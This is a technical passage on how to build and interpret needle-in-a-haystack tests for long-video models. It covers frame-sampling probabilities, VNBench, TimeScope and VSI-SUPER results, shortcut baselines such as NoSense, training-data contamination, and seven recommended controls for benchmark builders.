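Eltahir and colleagues separate the two problems by first showing the model each picture by itself. They were testing a method that lets a model read a long input in many short pieces. They used 33 pictures, each with a four-option question, and each picture replaced one frame of a long video. A picture counted towards a model's score only if the model could answer its question when shown the picture alone.

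Qwen3-VL-2B could do this for all 33 pictures, and InternVL3.5-2B for 29. Given 144 frames of video in a single pass, InternVL answered 22 of its 29 questions correctly, or 76%. Counting the other four pictures as failures would have lowered its score to 67%, but the length of the video would not have caused that nine-point drop.

With four options, a model will pass the check by luck for about a quarter of the pictures it can't read. Asking four times would fix this. The two models' scores also come from different sets of pictures. To compare models fairly, a builder can count only the pictures that all of them can read.

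With 33 needles, each one moves the accuracy by 3 points, and Eltahir and colleagues accordingly treat small gaps between their method and an earlier one as noise. The usual estimate of the sampling error is the standard error,

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of needles. For an accuracy of 90% on 33 needles, it is about 5 points, so the true figure could easily lie 10 points away.

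In their main comparison for InternVL, their method beat the single pass by five or six needles out of 29 at each of five video lengths, and they consider this gap real. A gap of five needles at one length would be weak evidence. It is more convincing because it appears at all five lengths, although every length was tested with the same 29 pictures.

Reducing the standard error to 2 points at an accuracy of 80% takes 400 needles, and telling two similar models apart takes many more. When Zhao and colleagues doubled VNBench from 1,350 items to 2,700, scores barely changed, with Gemini 1.5 Pro going from 66.7% to 66.0% and GPT-4o from 64.4% to 65.4%. But Gemini's lead shrank from 2.3 points to 0.6, so even 1,350 items were too few to establish which model was better. The standard error calculation also assumes that items are independent. VNBench makes nine items from each haystack, and a dark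 or cluttered video may cause a model to fail several of them, so the real error is probably somewhat larger.

### One item from log to mark

Suppose a builder wants to test ordering with a 60-minute street recording. The needles are four eight-second clips of a potter, a beekeeper, a fencer and a juggler. Nobody of the kind appears in the recording itself, and the model recognises all four when it sees each clip alone. After the insertions, the log contains these times:

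| Clip | Position in the original | Shift from earlier clips | Time in the finished video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter | 600 s | 0 s | 600 to 608 s |
| Beekeeper | 1,492 s | 8 s | 1,500 to 1,508 s |
| Fencer | 2,184 s | 16 s | 2,200 to 2,208 s |
| Juggler | 3,076 s | 24 s | 3,100 to 3,108 s |

The finished video lasts 3,632 seconds, 32 seconds longer than the original. At one frame per second, the model receives about eight frames of each clip.

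The script sorts the clips by start time and writes the question: "In what order do these four people appear in the video?" To make the wrong options, it swaps the first two people, the last two, or both pairs:

- potter, beekeeper, fencer, juggler (right)
- beekeeper, potter, fencer, juggler
- potter, beekeeper, juggler, fencer
- beekeeper, potter, juggler, fencer

A model that can identify only who came first is still left with two options. It also can't identify from the list which order the script started from, because swapping pairs in any of the four orders would produce the other three.

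The script then asks the question four times with the options in different places:

| Try | Letter of the right order | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | Right |
| 2 | C | C | Right |
| 3 | D | D | Right |
| 4 | B | A | Wrong |

Circular evaluation marks the item wrong, although it would have been marked right if the script had stopped after the first try. The builder should keep all four replies as well as the mark. In the fourth try, option A was "beekeeper, potter, fencer, juggler", so the model put the fencer before the juggler every time, and its answers differed only in the order of the first two clips.

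## Reading the scores: video length, needle position and frame sampling

A marking script can show that an answer is wrong, but not why. The model may have received a frame with the juggler and failed to recognise him, or forgotten when he appeared, which is a fault in the model. It may also have received no frame with the juggler and could only guess, often because of a setting that the builder can change. Both problems lower the score in the same way, so before comparing video lengths or models, a builder should work out how many needles appeared in the frames the model received.

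### The chance that a frame catches the needle

Suppose software takes *N* evenly spaced frames from a video of *T* seconds, so that they are *T*/*N* seconds apart. A needle of *d* seconds contains a frame if it starts no more than *d* seconds before one. In each gap between frames, the starting times that work are the last *d* seconds, which make up a share *d* ÷ (*T*/*N*) of the gap. If the needle is at least as long as the gap, every starting time works. For a needle that is equally likely to start anywhere, and ignoring small effects at the two ends of the video, the chance of a hit is

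min(1, *Nd*/*T*).

Even leading models usually train on at most about 256 frames, according to Hugging Face. In an eight-hour video (28,800 seconds), 256 frames are almost two minutes apart, so the probability that one of them lands in an eight-second clip is 256 × 8 ÷ 28,800, or 7%. If the question has four options, a model that correctly reads every clip it receives and guesses otherwise will score 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.25, or about 30%. This is close to the 25% expected from guessing alone, even though the model made no mistake on any clip it received.

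The table gives the chance of hitting an eight-second clip for other budgets and lengths:

| Frames | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 43% | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 256 | 100% | 57% | 28% | 7% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| 3,600 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the software instead takes *r* frames per second, then *N* = *rT* and the chance of sampling the needle is min(1, *rd*), regardless of the video's length. At one frame per second, the sample always includes a needle that lasts at least a second. However, a long enough video will fill the model's context, and the score will then drop for that reason instead.

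Sampling few frames lowers scores more on questions about several needles than on questions about one. With 256 frames from an hour of video, each eight-second clip has a 57% chance of being sampled, but the chance of sampling all of four randomly placed clips is only about 10% (0.57⁴). A model can sometimes pick the right order after seeing two or three of them, so the score doesn't have to fall that far. Questions about movement need several frames from the same clip. A clip gets *Nd*/*T* frames on average, so getting an average of 16 frames of a man swinging an axe for eight seconds in an eight-hour video takes 57,600 frames.

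The same reasoning can be run backwards, to estimate how well a model reads the needles it receives. If *h* is the share of needles that arrive, *a* the accuracy on those and *g* the accuracy on the rest, then

score = *ha* + (1 − *h*)*g*.

Suppose a model receives the needle in 7% of items (*h*) and guesses correctly on 25% of the rest (*g*). A score of 30% then means that its accuracy on the items where it received the needle (*a*) is close to 100%, while a score of 28% means that *a* is only about 67%. In a 400-item test, the model receives the needle in only about 28 items, and the score has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the test can't distinguish between models with these two scores. To measure understanding, test builders should shorten the video, lengthen the needle or raise the frame budget until *h* is close to 1.

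### Which failures come from missing frames

The surest method is to save the time of every frame the software sampled, compare those times with the needle log, and report accuracy separately for needles that appeared in the sampled frames and needles that didn't. The formula still helps when a benchmark gives scores only by video length. Zhao and colleagues divide VNBench's haystacks into three groups by length. In their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received one frame per second, so every one-second needle was included, while the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B received 64 frames per video regardless of length.

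| Model and task | 10–30 s | 30–60 s | 60–180 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B, retrieval | 91.3% | 85.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o, retrieval | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, retrieval | 92.7% | 92.0% | 87.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B, ordering | 86.7% | 86.7% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o, ordering | 83.7% | 76.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, ordering | 74.0% | 71.3% | 73.3% |

LLaVA-OneVision named the inserted fruit in 98% and 100% of the videos in the two shorter groups, but in only 62% of those in the longest group. Its 64 sampled frames include every one-second needle in a 60-second video but only 36% of them in a 180-second one. If the lengths in the longest group are spread evenly, the average is about 58%, so needles that fall between sampled frames can account for nearly the whole drop.

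A larger language model helped little with subtitles in the longest group of videos, where the versions of LLaVA-OneVision with 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters scored 66%, 66% and 72%. It helped far more with ordering, where they scored 1%, 17% and 33%.

GPT-4o's ordering score also fell, from 84% to 60%. It must have lost track of the order rather than missed needles because of sampling, since it received at least one frame of every needle and could still name 94% of them in the longest videos. Zhao and colleagues write that the commercial models' performance "does not fluctuate significantly" with length. That's fair for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but GPT-4o's overall score dropped from 70% on the shortest videos to 56% on the longest.

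The frame budget also affects the ranking. Zhao and colleagues describe an enormous gap between commercial and open models on ordering, but for LLaVA-OneVision-72B, much of that gap comes from videos where the sampled frames left out some needles. On videos of up to a minute, where this open model received every needle, it ordered them better than either commercial model did.

Another approach is to examine each wrong answer. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 video benchmarks, including VNBench and TimeScope. Two independent judges, one of them Claude Opus 5, examined the errors of a reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a further check used more frames. The paper attributed 88% of 194 errors on the very long videos of LongTimeScope, and 82.5% of 114 errors on TimeScope, to the protocol. This category appears to include both errors caused by too few frames and errors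 caused by faulty labels. A needle benchmark should have few faulty labels, so most of these errors probably occurred because the inserted clip fell between two sampled frames.

### Reading a heat map

Benchmark builders usually show results as a heat map like Kamradt's, with a column for each video length, a row for each needle depth and colour showing accuracy. For VNBench, Zhao and colleagues used 18 lengths, from 10 to 180 seconds, and 10 depths, from 0% to 90%, with 32 questions per cell, or 5,760 per model.

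Single cells are unreliable. The standard error of a cell with 32 questions can reach 9 points, and V-NIAH has only five needles, so one wrong answer changes a cell by 20 points. A dark cell surrounded by bright ones is most likely noise. Patterns across many cells are more informative, and three are common.

Zhao and colleagues found bright and dark bars in the scores of models that receive a fixed number of evenly spaced frames, such as Video-LLaVA with 8. The bars result from the sampling rather than the model's memory, because the frames fall at the same depths in every video. If the software takes the middle frame of each eighth of a video, the frames lie at depths of about 6%, 19%, 31%, 44% and so on. A one-second needle at 30% contains the frame at 31% in any video of up to 80 seconds, so the row for that depth is bright at those lengths. A needle at 20% starts just after one frame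 and ends long before the next, so its row is dark at every length.

To confirm that sampling is the cause, a builder can shift all the sampling times by half a gap. Bars caused by sampling will move, while a real weakness at some depth will stay put. Song and colleagues ran this check on 1,103 failures from their whole audit, and the answer changed in 108 of them, or 10%. The share is small, but most of those questions weren't about one-second needles.

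A second pattern is weaker recall of needles in the middle of the video. LLaMA-VID and LLaVA-NeXT-Video, which took in frames sequentially at one per second, did better on needles near the start and end than on those in between. Language models often show the same weakness with long texts. If the log confirms that the model received the frames containing the needle, the error comes from the model.

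The third pattern is a drop in accuracy at all depths once the video reaches the context limit. Zhang and colleagues found one for a version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video with a context of 32,000 tokens. At 144 tokens per frame, that context holds about 220 frames, and accuracy fell sharply beyond roughly 200. They then extended the context without further training by rescaling how the model encodes each token's position, but this helped only a little. A builder can predict where the drop will come by dividing the context length by the number of tokens per frame.

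A map that is bright everywhere mainly shows that the test was too short for the model. The maps for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro look like this for fruits in videos of up to three minutes, and both models could process far more than 180 frames.

### Scores from 2024

LongVA was the strongest model in Zhang and colleagues' own test, V-NIAH. In June 2024 it answered the questions almost perfectly up to about 2,000 frames, beyond its training length and equivalent to 33 minutes of video at one frame per second. This was a large advance at the time over models limited to a few hundred frames, but the test only required finding one striking picture.

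VNBench showed how much depends on the task. These are the 2024 results for videos of up to three minutes, under circular evaluation:

| Model | Frames | Retrieval | Ordering | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 per second | 90.7% | 72.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1 per second | 95.3% | 73.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1 per second | 93.7% | 29.5% | 23.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 64 | 78.2% | 68.7% | 29.3% |
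| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1 per second | 69.1% | 12.4% | 20.0% |
| ST-LLM | 32 | 51.3% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B | 8 | 23.8% | 1.1% | 12.4% |

Qwen2-VL-7B clearly received the evidence but couldn't use it. It named a single inserted subtitle in 98% of videos but put four in order in only 16%. If the builders had tested only subtitle retrieval, the model would have looked about as good as GPT-4o, which ordered the four correctly 88% of the time.

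Ordering was harder still when the needles were action clips. On VNBench-Act, GPT-4o identified a single action in 85.6% of items but put four actions in the correct order in only 11.3%, and counted actions correctly in 10.0%. If it recognises each action 85.6% of the time, independently of the others, it should recognise all four in about 54% of items. Unrecognised clips therefore explain only part of the gap between 85.6% and 11.3%. The rest presumably comes from difficulty keeping track of when each action happened, though circular evaluation also contributes.

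On VNBench-Long, with videos of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the subtitle every time, named the fruit in 90% to 93% of items, and put four subtitles or four fruits in the correct order in 87% to 97%. The scores move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests about 30 items for each task and length, too few for the differences between lengths to be meaningful. The scores showed no sign of declining up to 30 minutes, at least for needles this easy to recognise.

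### Hours of video, 2025 and 2026

When Hugging Face released TimeScope in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that still performed well on videos longer than an hour. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, did well at listing words shown at different points in a video but poorly at counting movements. Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters had nearly identical curves, which levelled off at about the same video length.

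Hugging Face concludes that more parameters don't by themselves let a model handle longer videos. The formula suggests that frame sampling is a simpler explanation for at least part of this result. With 256 frames, a 7.5-second clip is certain to be sampled only in videos of up to 32 minutes. In longer videos, the chance of sampling the clip falls equally for every model with that frame budget. If small and large models received the same frames and could all read the clips, we would expect their curves to be identical.

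In November 2025, Bai, Cai and colleagues reported in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* that the largest Qwen3-VL model scored 100% on videos of up to 30 minutes and 99.5% at about two hours. They inserted a single frame into each video and sampled the video at one frame per second. A 30-minute video filled the 256,000-token context the model was trained on. For two-hour videos, they extended the context to a million tokens by adjusting the position encoding. Zhang and colleagues had gained little from a similar adjustment a year earlier, so this result is progress on the context limit.

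Accuracy this high also means that the needle reached the model practically every time, so sampling had little effect on the score and the test measured memory over 7,200 frames. It didn't test fine detail. The software adjusted the resolution to stay within a fixed token budget, and a million tokens over two hours is about 140 per frame. The model can still recognize a conspicuous picture that fills the frame at that resolution, but it may miss a red car at the far end of a street.

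The newest results are from October 2026. Song and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the same 300 questions from each benchmark with four different frame budgets:

| Frames | TimeScope | LongTimeScope | Expected hit rate on LongTimeScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64% | 28% | 1% |
| 128 | 78% | 29% | 3% |
| 512 | 89% | 40% | 14% |
| 600 | 91% | 45% | 16% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, applies the formula to a single 7.5-second clip in a video of 7 hours and 40 minutes, LongTimeScope's average video length.

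On TimeScope, Opus 5 has little left to gain. On LongTimeScope, it scored 45% with 600 frames, when it should have received only about one clip in six. With 32 frames it received almost none and scored 28%, so that is roughly its score without the evidence. If it scores 28% on clips it doesn't receive and 100% on those it does, the equation above predicts 31%, 38% and 40% for the three larger budgets. The actual scores were 29%, 40% and 45%. The last is five points above the prediction, which is within two standard errors. The calculation is rough because some questions involve several clips, but it suggests that Opus 5 understood nearly every clip it received and that its LongTimeScope score mostly measures the frame budget.

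Opus 5 scored 28% with 32 frames, above the 17% expected by chance, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 16% with the same number of frames. Neither model can have received more than a handful of clips, so the 12-point difference between them has almost nothing to do with video. Opus 5 may be better at ruling out implausible options. With 8 frames, Gemini scored 12%, below chance, perhaps because it sometimes declined to choose. Declining is better for someone who wants to rely on a model's claims, but multiple-choice marking penalises it.

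VNBench is also close to its ceiling. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 79.5% in 2024 with one try per question, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 90% on a sample of the questions with 128 frames, also with one try. With 32 frames it scored 74%, and with 8 it scored 41%. The questions were the same at each frame count, so the 49-point difference between 8 and 128 frames comes from the extra frames.

### Agents that search the video

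The formula assumes evenly spaced frames, so it does not apply to a model that chooses which parts of a video to load, as Gemini does in its agentic mode. In principle, such a model can find an eight-second clip using far fewer than 3,600 frames if a first skim gives it a hint of where to look. There may be no such hint when the clip is unrelated to the lecture it was spliced into.

Most published scores for current agents are for natural video. Song and colleagues tested five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 840 difficult questions from 76 benchmarks. Opus 5's accuracy was about 20 points higher when it had tools for inspecting the video than when it received a fixed set of frames, but the questions aren't a needle test, so the results don't show how accuracy varies with needle depth.

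In the agents' logs, Opus 5 extracted a similar number of images whatever the video's length, while GPT-6 Astra went through every stored frame of short clips and mixed several methods on long ones. All three leading agents did worse on videos longer than ten minutes. To interpret an agent's score on a needle test, a builder would need a log for each question recording whether the agent ever looked at the part of the video containing the needle.

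Searching also can't help an agent find a needle that is no longer in the video file. Song and colleagues stored at most 1,024 frames per video for the agents. In an eight-hour video, those frames are 28 seconds apart, so an eight-second clip has a 28% chance of appearing in the file. A builder who tests an agent should give it the original video, or at least check that the converted file still contains the needle.

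### What happens beyond 512 frames

Sampling more frames helps a model only if it can use them. Zhao and colleagues trained six versions of one model with 16 to 128 frames per video. The VNBench score rose from 23% to 40%, with a small dip between 48 and 64 frames. Retrieval and ordering improved, but counting hardly did. At 128 frames, nearly every needle in these short videos reaches the model, so the remaining errors must have causes other than frame sampling.

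Song and colleagues included natural benchmarks in a diagnostic sweep that raised the frame budget from 32 to 1,024, with each frame reduced to 224 pixels on its short side. Only scores on TimeScope and LongTimeScope kept rising from 512 to 1,024 frames. This could mean that the natural benchmarks don't really test long video, since 512 frames seem to be enough for them.

The sweep supports the narrower claim that, for the model and resolution tested, doubling the frames beyond 512 added little evidence that the model could use to answer correctly on natural benchmarks. Those benchmarks are therefore a poor way to check whether a system can catch brief events in hours of footage, and a needle test with short clips is a better one.

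But a flat curve can also mean that the model fails to use the extra frames, or that the answer depends on details too small to see at 224 pixels. Song and colleagues caution that the gains depend on the model's ability to handle long contexts, and that other benchmarks may still demand a lot of that ability. Results from a second sweep are consistent with this. It used higher-resolution frames on 30 benchmarks whose videos averaged at least five minutes, and scores on nine of them were still rising at the 600-frame limit.

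A needle test also isn't more demanding just because scores keep improving with more frames. On LongTimeScope, going from 512 to 1,024 frames doubles the expected hit rate from 14% to 28%, so any model that can read the clips will improve. Adding frames doesn't produce the same gain on a question about a five-minute argument in a two-hour film, because 512 frames already include about 21 from the argument. The model may still misunderstand who started it.

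## Finding out whether the test can be passed by a shortcut

A model can receive the needle and answer correctly, yet lack the ability the test was built to measure. For example, a program that remembers almost nothing should fail a test of whether a model remembers four hours of video. If it passes, it has used a *shortcut*. Inserted needles offer more shortcuts than natural content does because insertion leaves traces.

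### What gives an inserted needle away

Suppose a builder splices a picture of a banana on a park bench into the two-hour street recording. Thousands of frames show the same street from the same camera and one doesn't, so a program can find the needle by looking for the odd frame out, without reading the question. The splice also leaves a cut on either side. A fixed street camera produces no cuts of its own, so the two biggest jumps between neighbouring frames will usually mark where the needle starts and ends. The question also names what the picture shows, so a program that compares the words "banana on a park bench" with every frame will probably get its best match at the needle.

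A red car in the original footage is much harder to find by a shortcut. It looks like the rest of the traffic and appears without a cut, and the words "red car" may match dozens of other frames almost as well.

Some insertion methods remove some of these clues. VSI-SUPER Recall edits teddy bears into room tours without leaving a cut. Every clip in *NeMo*'s montages starts with a cut, so a cut doesn't reveal which clip is the needle. But the questions in both tests still describe what to look for.

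### Matching words to single frames

Yang and colleagues designed VSI-SUPER to require what they call spatial supersensing, which roughly means building up a model of a space while watching it and keeping that model up to date. Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, tested this with a program that does nothing of the kind. They call it NoSense, and it answers a VSI-SUPER Recall question in four steps:

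1. It takes one frame per second and turns each frame into a vector with SigLIP 2, a model that gives similar vectors to a picture and a text that fits it.
2. It compares every frame with the name of the object, such as "teddy bear", and keeps the four best matches in the order in which they occur.
3. It compares each of these four frames with the object combined with each place in the answer options, such as a bed, a bathtub, a sink and the floor.
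4. It picks the option whose order of places fits the four frames best.

NoSense processes each frame separately and contains no language model. Its memory holds four frames, and its only information about time is which of the four came first. Guessing among four options would score 25%.

| Video length | NoSense | NoSense, searching with the whole question | Cambrian-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98.3% | 90.0% | 45.0% |
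| 30 minutes | 98.3% | 81.7% | 41.7% |
| 60 minutes | 96.7% | 75.0% | 40.0% |

Each length has 60 questions, so NoSense got one wrong at 10 minutes, one at 30 and two at 60. At two and four hours it still scored about 95%. Cambrian-S, the model that Yang and colleagues built for such tasks, got more than half the questions wrong at every length in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has no special method for this benchmark, scored about 41.5% at 60 minutes.

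The result doesn't depend on careful tuning. In the middle column, NoSense searched with the raw question instead of first picking out the object's name. This lowered its scores by 8 to 22 points, but it stayed far ahead of Cambrian-S. It also stayed ahead with three weaker image-text matchers.

Yang and colleagues had looked for shortcuts themselves by testing models that received only the question, only a single frame or only captions. No single frame can show four places, and the captions covered only 32 frames per video. A four-hour video has 14,400 frames at one per second, so each edited frame had about a 0.2% chance of being among those 32. The model given captions failed because they lacked the evidence, which made VSI-SUPER Recall look more resistant to shortcuts than it is. A builder who tries out a simple method should check that its input includes the needle.

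In a reply dated 20 November 2025, which Udandarao and colleagues print in full, Yang and colleagues call the experiments sound but object to the conclusion. They had assumed that a model processes the video before it receives the question, just as people notice things without knowing what they'll be asked later. NoSense instead uses the question to decide which frames to keep. Yang and colleagues concede that their paper didn't make this assumption clear.

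Hiding the question until the end would help only if the builder also limited what the program can store. Otherwise, NoSense could keep the vectors of all 14,400 frames, which would take up less than 100 megabytes, and select the same four frames as before once the question came. To measure memory, a builder has to cap the storage or ask about something that a separate description of each frame doesn't preserve.

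NoSense shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any other model uses it. Udandarao and colleagues consider it plausible that Cambrian-S benefits from a similar shortcut, because it also stores selected frames and searches them with the question. Still, a model that scores 40% on a test where a simple matcher scores 97% evidently isn't using the shortcut well.

### Playing the same rooms again

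A builder can check whether a method relies on a shortcut by changing the video so that the shortcut fails but the right answer stays the same. Udandarao and colleagues did this with VSI-SUPER Count, where a model counts objects across joined room tours. They joined each of the 10-minute videos to itself up to five times. The repeats add no new objects, so the right answer doesn't change.

| Times the video plays | Length | Cambrian-S score |
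|---|---|---|
| Once | 10 minutes | 42.0% |
| Three times | 30 minutes | 3.6% |
| Six times | 60 minutes | 0% |

The score is mean relative accuracy, which gives full marks for a count less than 5% off, partial marks for larger errors, and nothing for a count off by 50% or more. A model that correctly counts ten chairs in a video, then counts them again each time the video repeats, will answer 30 after three plays and score zero. The predicted counts grew roughly in proportion to the number of plays. Cambrian-S showed no such collapse on ordinary VSI-SUPER Count videos of the same lengths, so length wasn't the cause.

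The failure follows from how Cambrian-S counts. It predicts each next frame, and when a prediction is badly wrong, it treats that as the start of a new scene. It then records a count for the scene that just ended, clears its short-term store and starts again from zero. At the end it combines the counts. This works as long as every scene is a new room, as it is in VSI-SUPER Count. But someone filming a real home will walk back through rooms such as the kitchen, and the same objects can then be counted again.

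Repeating a video simulates about the easiest return visit possible, since the frames are identical to the earlier ones. A person who comes back to a kitchen usually sees it from another angle, perhaps with a chair moved. In their reply, Yang and colleagues accept the result as a limitation they already knew about. They had left out repeated scenes because these make a general solution much harder to find, and they say they probably need to add them to the next version.

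Udandarao and colleagues studied only this family of tests and mainly one model, so their results don't show how common such failures are. NoSense is evidence about VSI-SUPER Recall itself, whatever model is tested on it. The repeated videos are instead evidence about the counting method in Cambrian-S, because a method that recognised the repeated rooms would have kept its score.

### Searching a montage piece by piece

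*NeMo* includes a shortcut test of its own. Its questions only ask when a needle appears, so a program can cut the montage into short pieces and search them one after another. It never has to take in the whole video. The researchers did this with LongVU-7B, a small open model, and compared the result with models that received the whole montage. These are the scores for finding objects, at a temporal IoU threshold of 0.7:

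| Method | Short montages | Medium montages |
|---|---|---|
| LongVU-7B, whole montage | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whole montage | 28.0% | 8.9% |
| LongVU-7B, piece by piece | 29.8% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole montage | 65.8% | 48.2% |

Searching piece by piece nearly doubled the small model's score on short montages. It also put the small model slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is about ten times its size and the best open model on this task. So scores like those of the open models are not evidence that a model can connect distant parts of a video.

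Gemini 1.5 Pro scored far higher than the shortcut, so the shortcut as tested doesn't explain its result. But a better model might also search the pieces better. The published comparison doesn't include a run of Gemini itself piece by piece, so we can't tell from it how much Gemini gains from seeing the whole montage.

### Five levels of attack on 115 benchmarks

In their audit of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, Song and colleagues try shortcuts in order of how much information they use. They call each shortcut method an attacker and measure how easily a benchmark can be exploited as

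exploitability = accuracy of the best attacker − accuracy from guessing.

A benchmark *breaks* at the first level where the best attacker scores within five percentage points of a reference model that receives the video normally. The reference model is usually Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames.

| Level | What the attackers receive in addition | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options | 17 |
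| Text | The question | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions from the test, with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 frames in random order, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None | | 38 |

On 35 benchmarks, an attacker that never sees a frame does about as well as a model with the video. In ExAct, a test about sports and other skills, Claude Opus 5 picked the right option in 240 of 300 items without seeing the video or the question. In one of those items, the right option was the only one with "participant" instead of "player" and the only one without a reason for its advice.

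The share of benchmarks that an attacker can break without seeing any frame rose from 19% for those released up to 2024 to 34% for those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that language models now write many of the questions and options, and leave patterns that other language models can pick up. This favors fixed rules like those of VNBench, which draw right and wrong answers from the same list.

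The scores for three needle benchmarks support this:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Question only | One frame | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNBench | 25% | 26% | 25% | 74% |
| TimeScope | about 17% | 40% | 42% | 53% |
| LongTimeScope | about 17% | 30% | 36% | 16% |

On VNBench, a model without the video does no better than guessing, so the score comes almost entirely from the frames. But the needles are easy to put into words, and models that read captions instead of the frames scored 52% to 60%, depending on the kind of caption.

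TimeScope is much weaker in this respect. A model scores 40% from the question alone, and adding 32 frames raises the score by only 12 points. On LongTimeScope, adding frames lowered the score. Of 267 questions that the same model answered both with and without the video, it got 71 right only without it and 24 right only with it. With so few frames from such long videos, the model saw mostly irrelevant footage. The prompts also differed. Without the video, the model was told to guess the most likely answer, which may have stopped it from declining to answer.

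The question-only score of 30% is close to the 28% that Opus 5 scored with 32 frames, so a model can apparently score about that well from the question and options alone.

### Answers the model may already know

In TimeScope, one item can reveal the answer to another because its builders used the same needles in videos of different lengths. Two of its items, one with a three-minute video and one with an hour-long video, ask what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee. Both have the same six options and the same answer, that she takes notes. An attacker that has seen the answer to one item can copy it to the other.

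A model that answers each item in a separate session can't do this during the test. But if one of the items was in its training data, it may have learned the answer for every length. A builder who reuses needles to study the effect of video length should therefore keep all versions of an item private.

Li and colleagues had the same worry about single-picture tests. Song and colleagues looked for signs of this by searching Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for the exact wording of benchmark questions. They found 58% of TimeScope's questions, 57% of LongTimeScope's and 16% of VNBench's. A match shows only that the sentence was public, and short questions can easily occur elsewhere. VNBench's question-only score is also close to guessing, so knowing the wording evidently doesn't reveal the answers.

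The simplest protection is to use new material. *NeMo* uses recent television programmes, which the researchers checked against widely used training sets. They can also add new programmes later. A builder with older needles can keep the question and replace the clip that answers it. If the new clip shows the girl reading a book and the model still answers that she takes notes, it's probably relying on memory or on what sounds likely.

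### Seven controls, in the order to run them

The example is the earlier four-option question about the order in which a potter, a beekeeper, a fencer and a juggler appear in a street recording. The checks that take the least work come first, and the first three detect faults that would make the later results hard to interpret.

1. Ask the question without the video. The score should be close to 25%. With 400 such items, the standard error is about 2 points, so a score of 30% or more means that the wording or the options give something away. The builder should fix this before going on.

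2. Show the original recording without the needles. The score should again be near 25%, unless the model says that it can't find the people. If it does better here than without any video, the recording itself contains evidence, perhaps a real street juggler. If the model confidently gives an order for four people who never appear, the builder has learned something that matters a good deal to anyone checking its claims.

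3. Show the needles without the haystack, as Eltahir and colleagues did. Now the score should be close to 100%. If it isn't, a low score on the full video is no evidence of trouble with length.

4. Run a single-frame matcher. For this item, it would find the best frame for each of the four people and sort the four times. If it scores about as well as the video model, the test can't distinguish following a video from searching it. Any ordering question that names its needles is open to this, since four searches and a sort will answer it. A question about movement, such as how many balls the juggler drops, is much harder to answer this way.

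5. Add distractors. The builder could insert a second potter, who glazes a bowl, and ask about the one working at the wheel. If the model's score falls sharply, it had probably been choosing whatever stood out or fitted the word "potter". If only the matcher's score falls, the model was using more than the matcher was. The false chains by Li and colleagues and the same-source clips in *NeMo* do the same job. Someone has to confirm that each distractor really is a wrong answer, or the control will punish a model for being right.

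6. Shuffle the frames. A question about order should now be impossible, so the score should fall to about 25%. The builder has to remove the frames' timestamps from the prompt first, because a model could use them to put the frames back in order. If the score stays high, the frames may carry their own times, for instance in a clock at the edge of the picture. For a question about what a single picture shows, shuffling should change little, and that isn't a fault.

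7. Play the video twice. The order in which the four people first appear stays the same, and so does the number of different people. If the model now counts eight, it counts appearances rather than people. The builder should also test an unrepeated video of the same total length, as Udandarao and colleagues did, to separate the effect of repetition from that of length. Some questions change their right answer in this control. A clip that appeared three times now appears six times, and a question about when the potter appears has two right answers.

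Many natural benchmarks would do badly on the sixth control. Across 51 benchmarks, Song and colleagues found that models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. Models kept more than 90% on six of 15 benchmarks presented in their papers as measuring reasoning about time.

The controls a builder needs depend on the claim. A builder who only wants to show that a system can find a brief clip needs the first three, and can use the matcher as a baseline that takes little compute. Claims about order also need the fourth and sixth, while a claim about keeping track of objects needs the last. A test that passes all seven may still have a shortcut they don't detect, and Song and colleagues give the same warning about the 38 benchmarks that survived their attacks.

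### When the answer is right anyway

In their reply, Yang and colleagues also compare NoSense to pressing Ctrl+F in a text document. A search function can find the sentence inserted in a needle test for text, but people still consider the test useful for measuring how well a language model uses a long context. They argue that, likewise, VSI-SUPER Recall isn't a bad test for video models just because a tool can solve it.

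This is right about the marking, because when NoSense chooses the correct order of places, its answer matches the record even if it used a shortcut. The comparison also works reasonably well for a model that receives the frames once and has no tools, because the builder knows that the model can't run a search.

It works less well for a system whose inner workings the builder doesn't know, or for an agent that can write and run programs. Such a system could build something like NoSense during the test. Its high score would be evidence that it can search, which is useful, but not that it remembers or understands the space it has seen. Low scores are easier to interpret. If a model can't put four teddy bears in order when a frame matcher can, it has a weakness, whichever ability the test was meant to measure.

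The person with the street recording may not care how a system finds the red car, but a shortcut may stop working outside the test. NoSense keeps exactly four frames because every video in VSI-SUPER Recall has four edited frames. If seven red cars pass, it will miss at least three, and if none pass, it will still return four frames.

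## Human checking of natural long video: cost, errors and planted checks

Someone has to watch the original street recording to find out whether a red car passes. This takes time, and people make mistakes, so anyone who relies on their verdicts needs to know roughly how often they are wrong.

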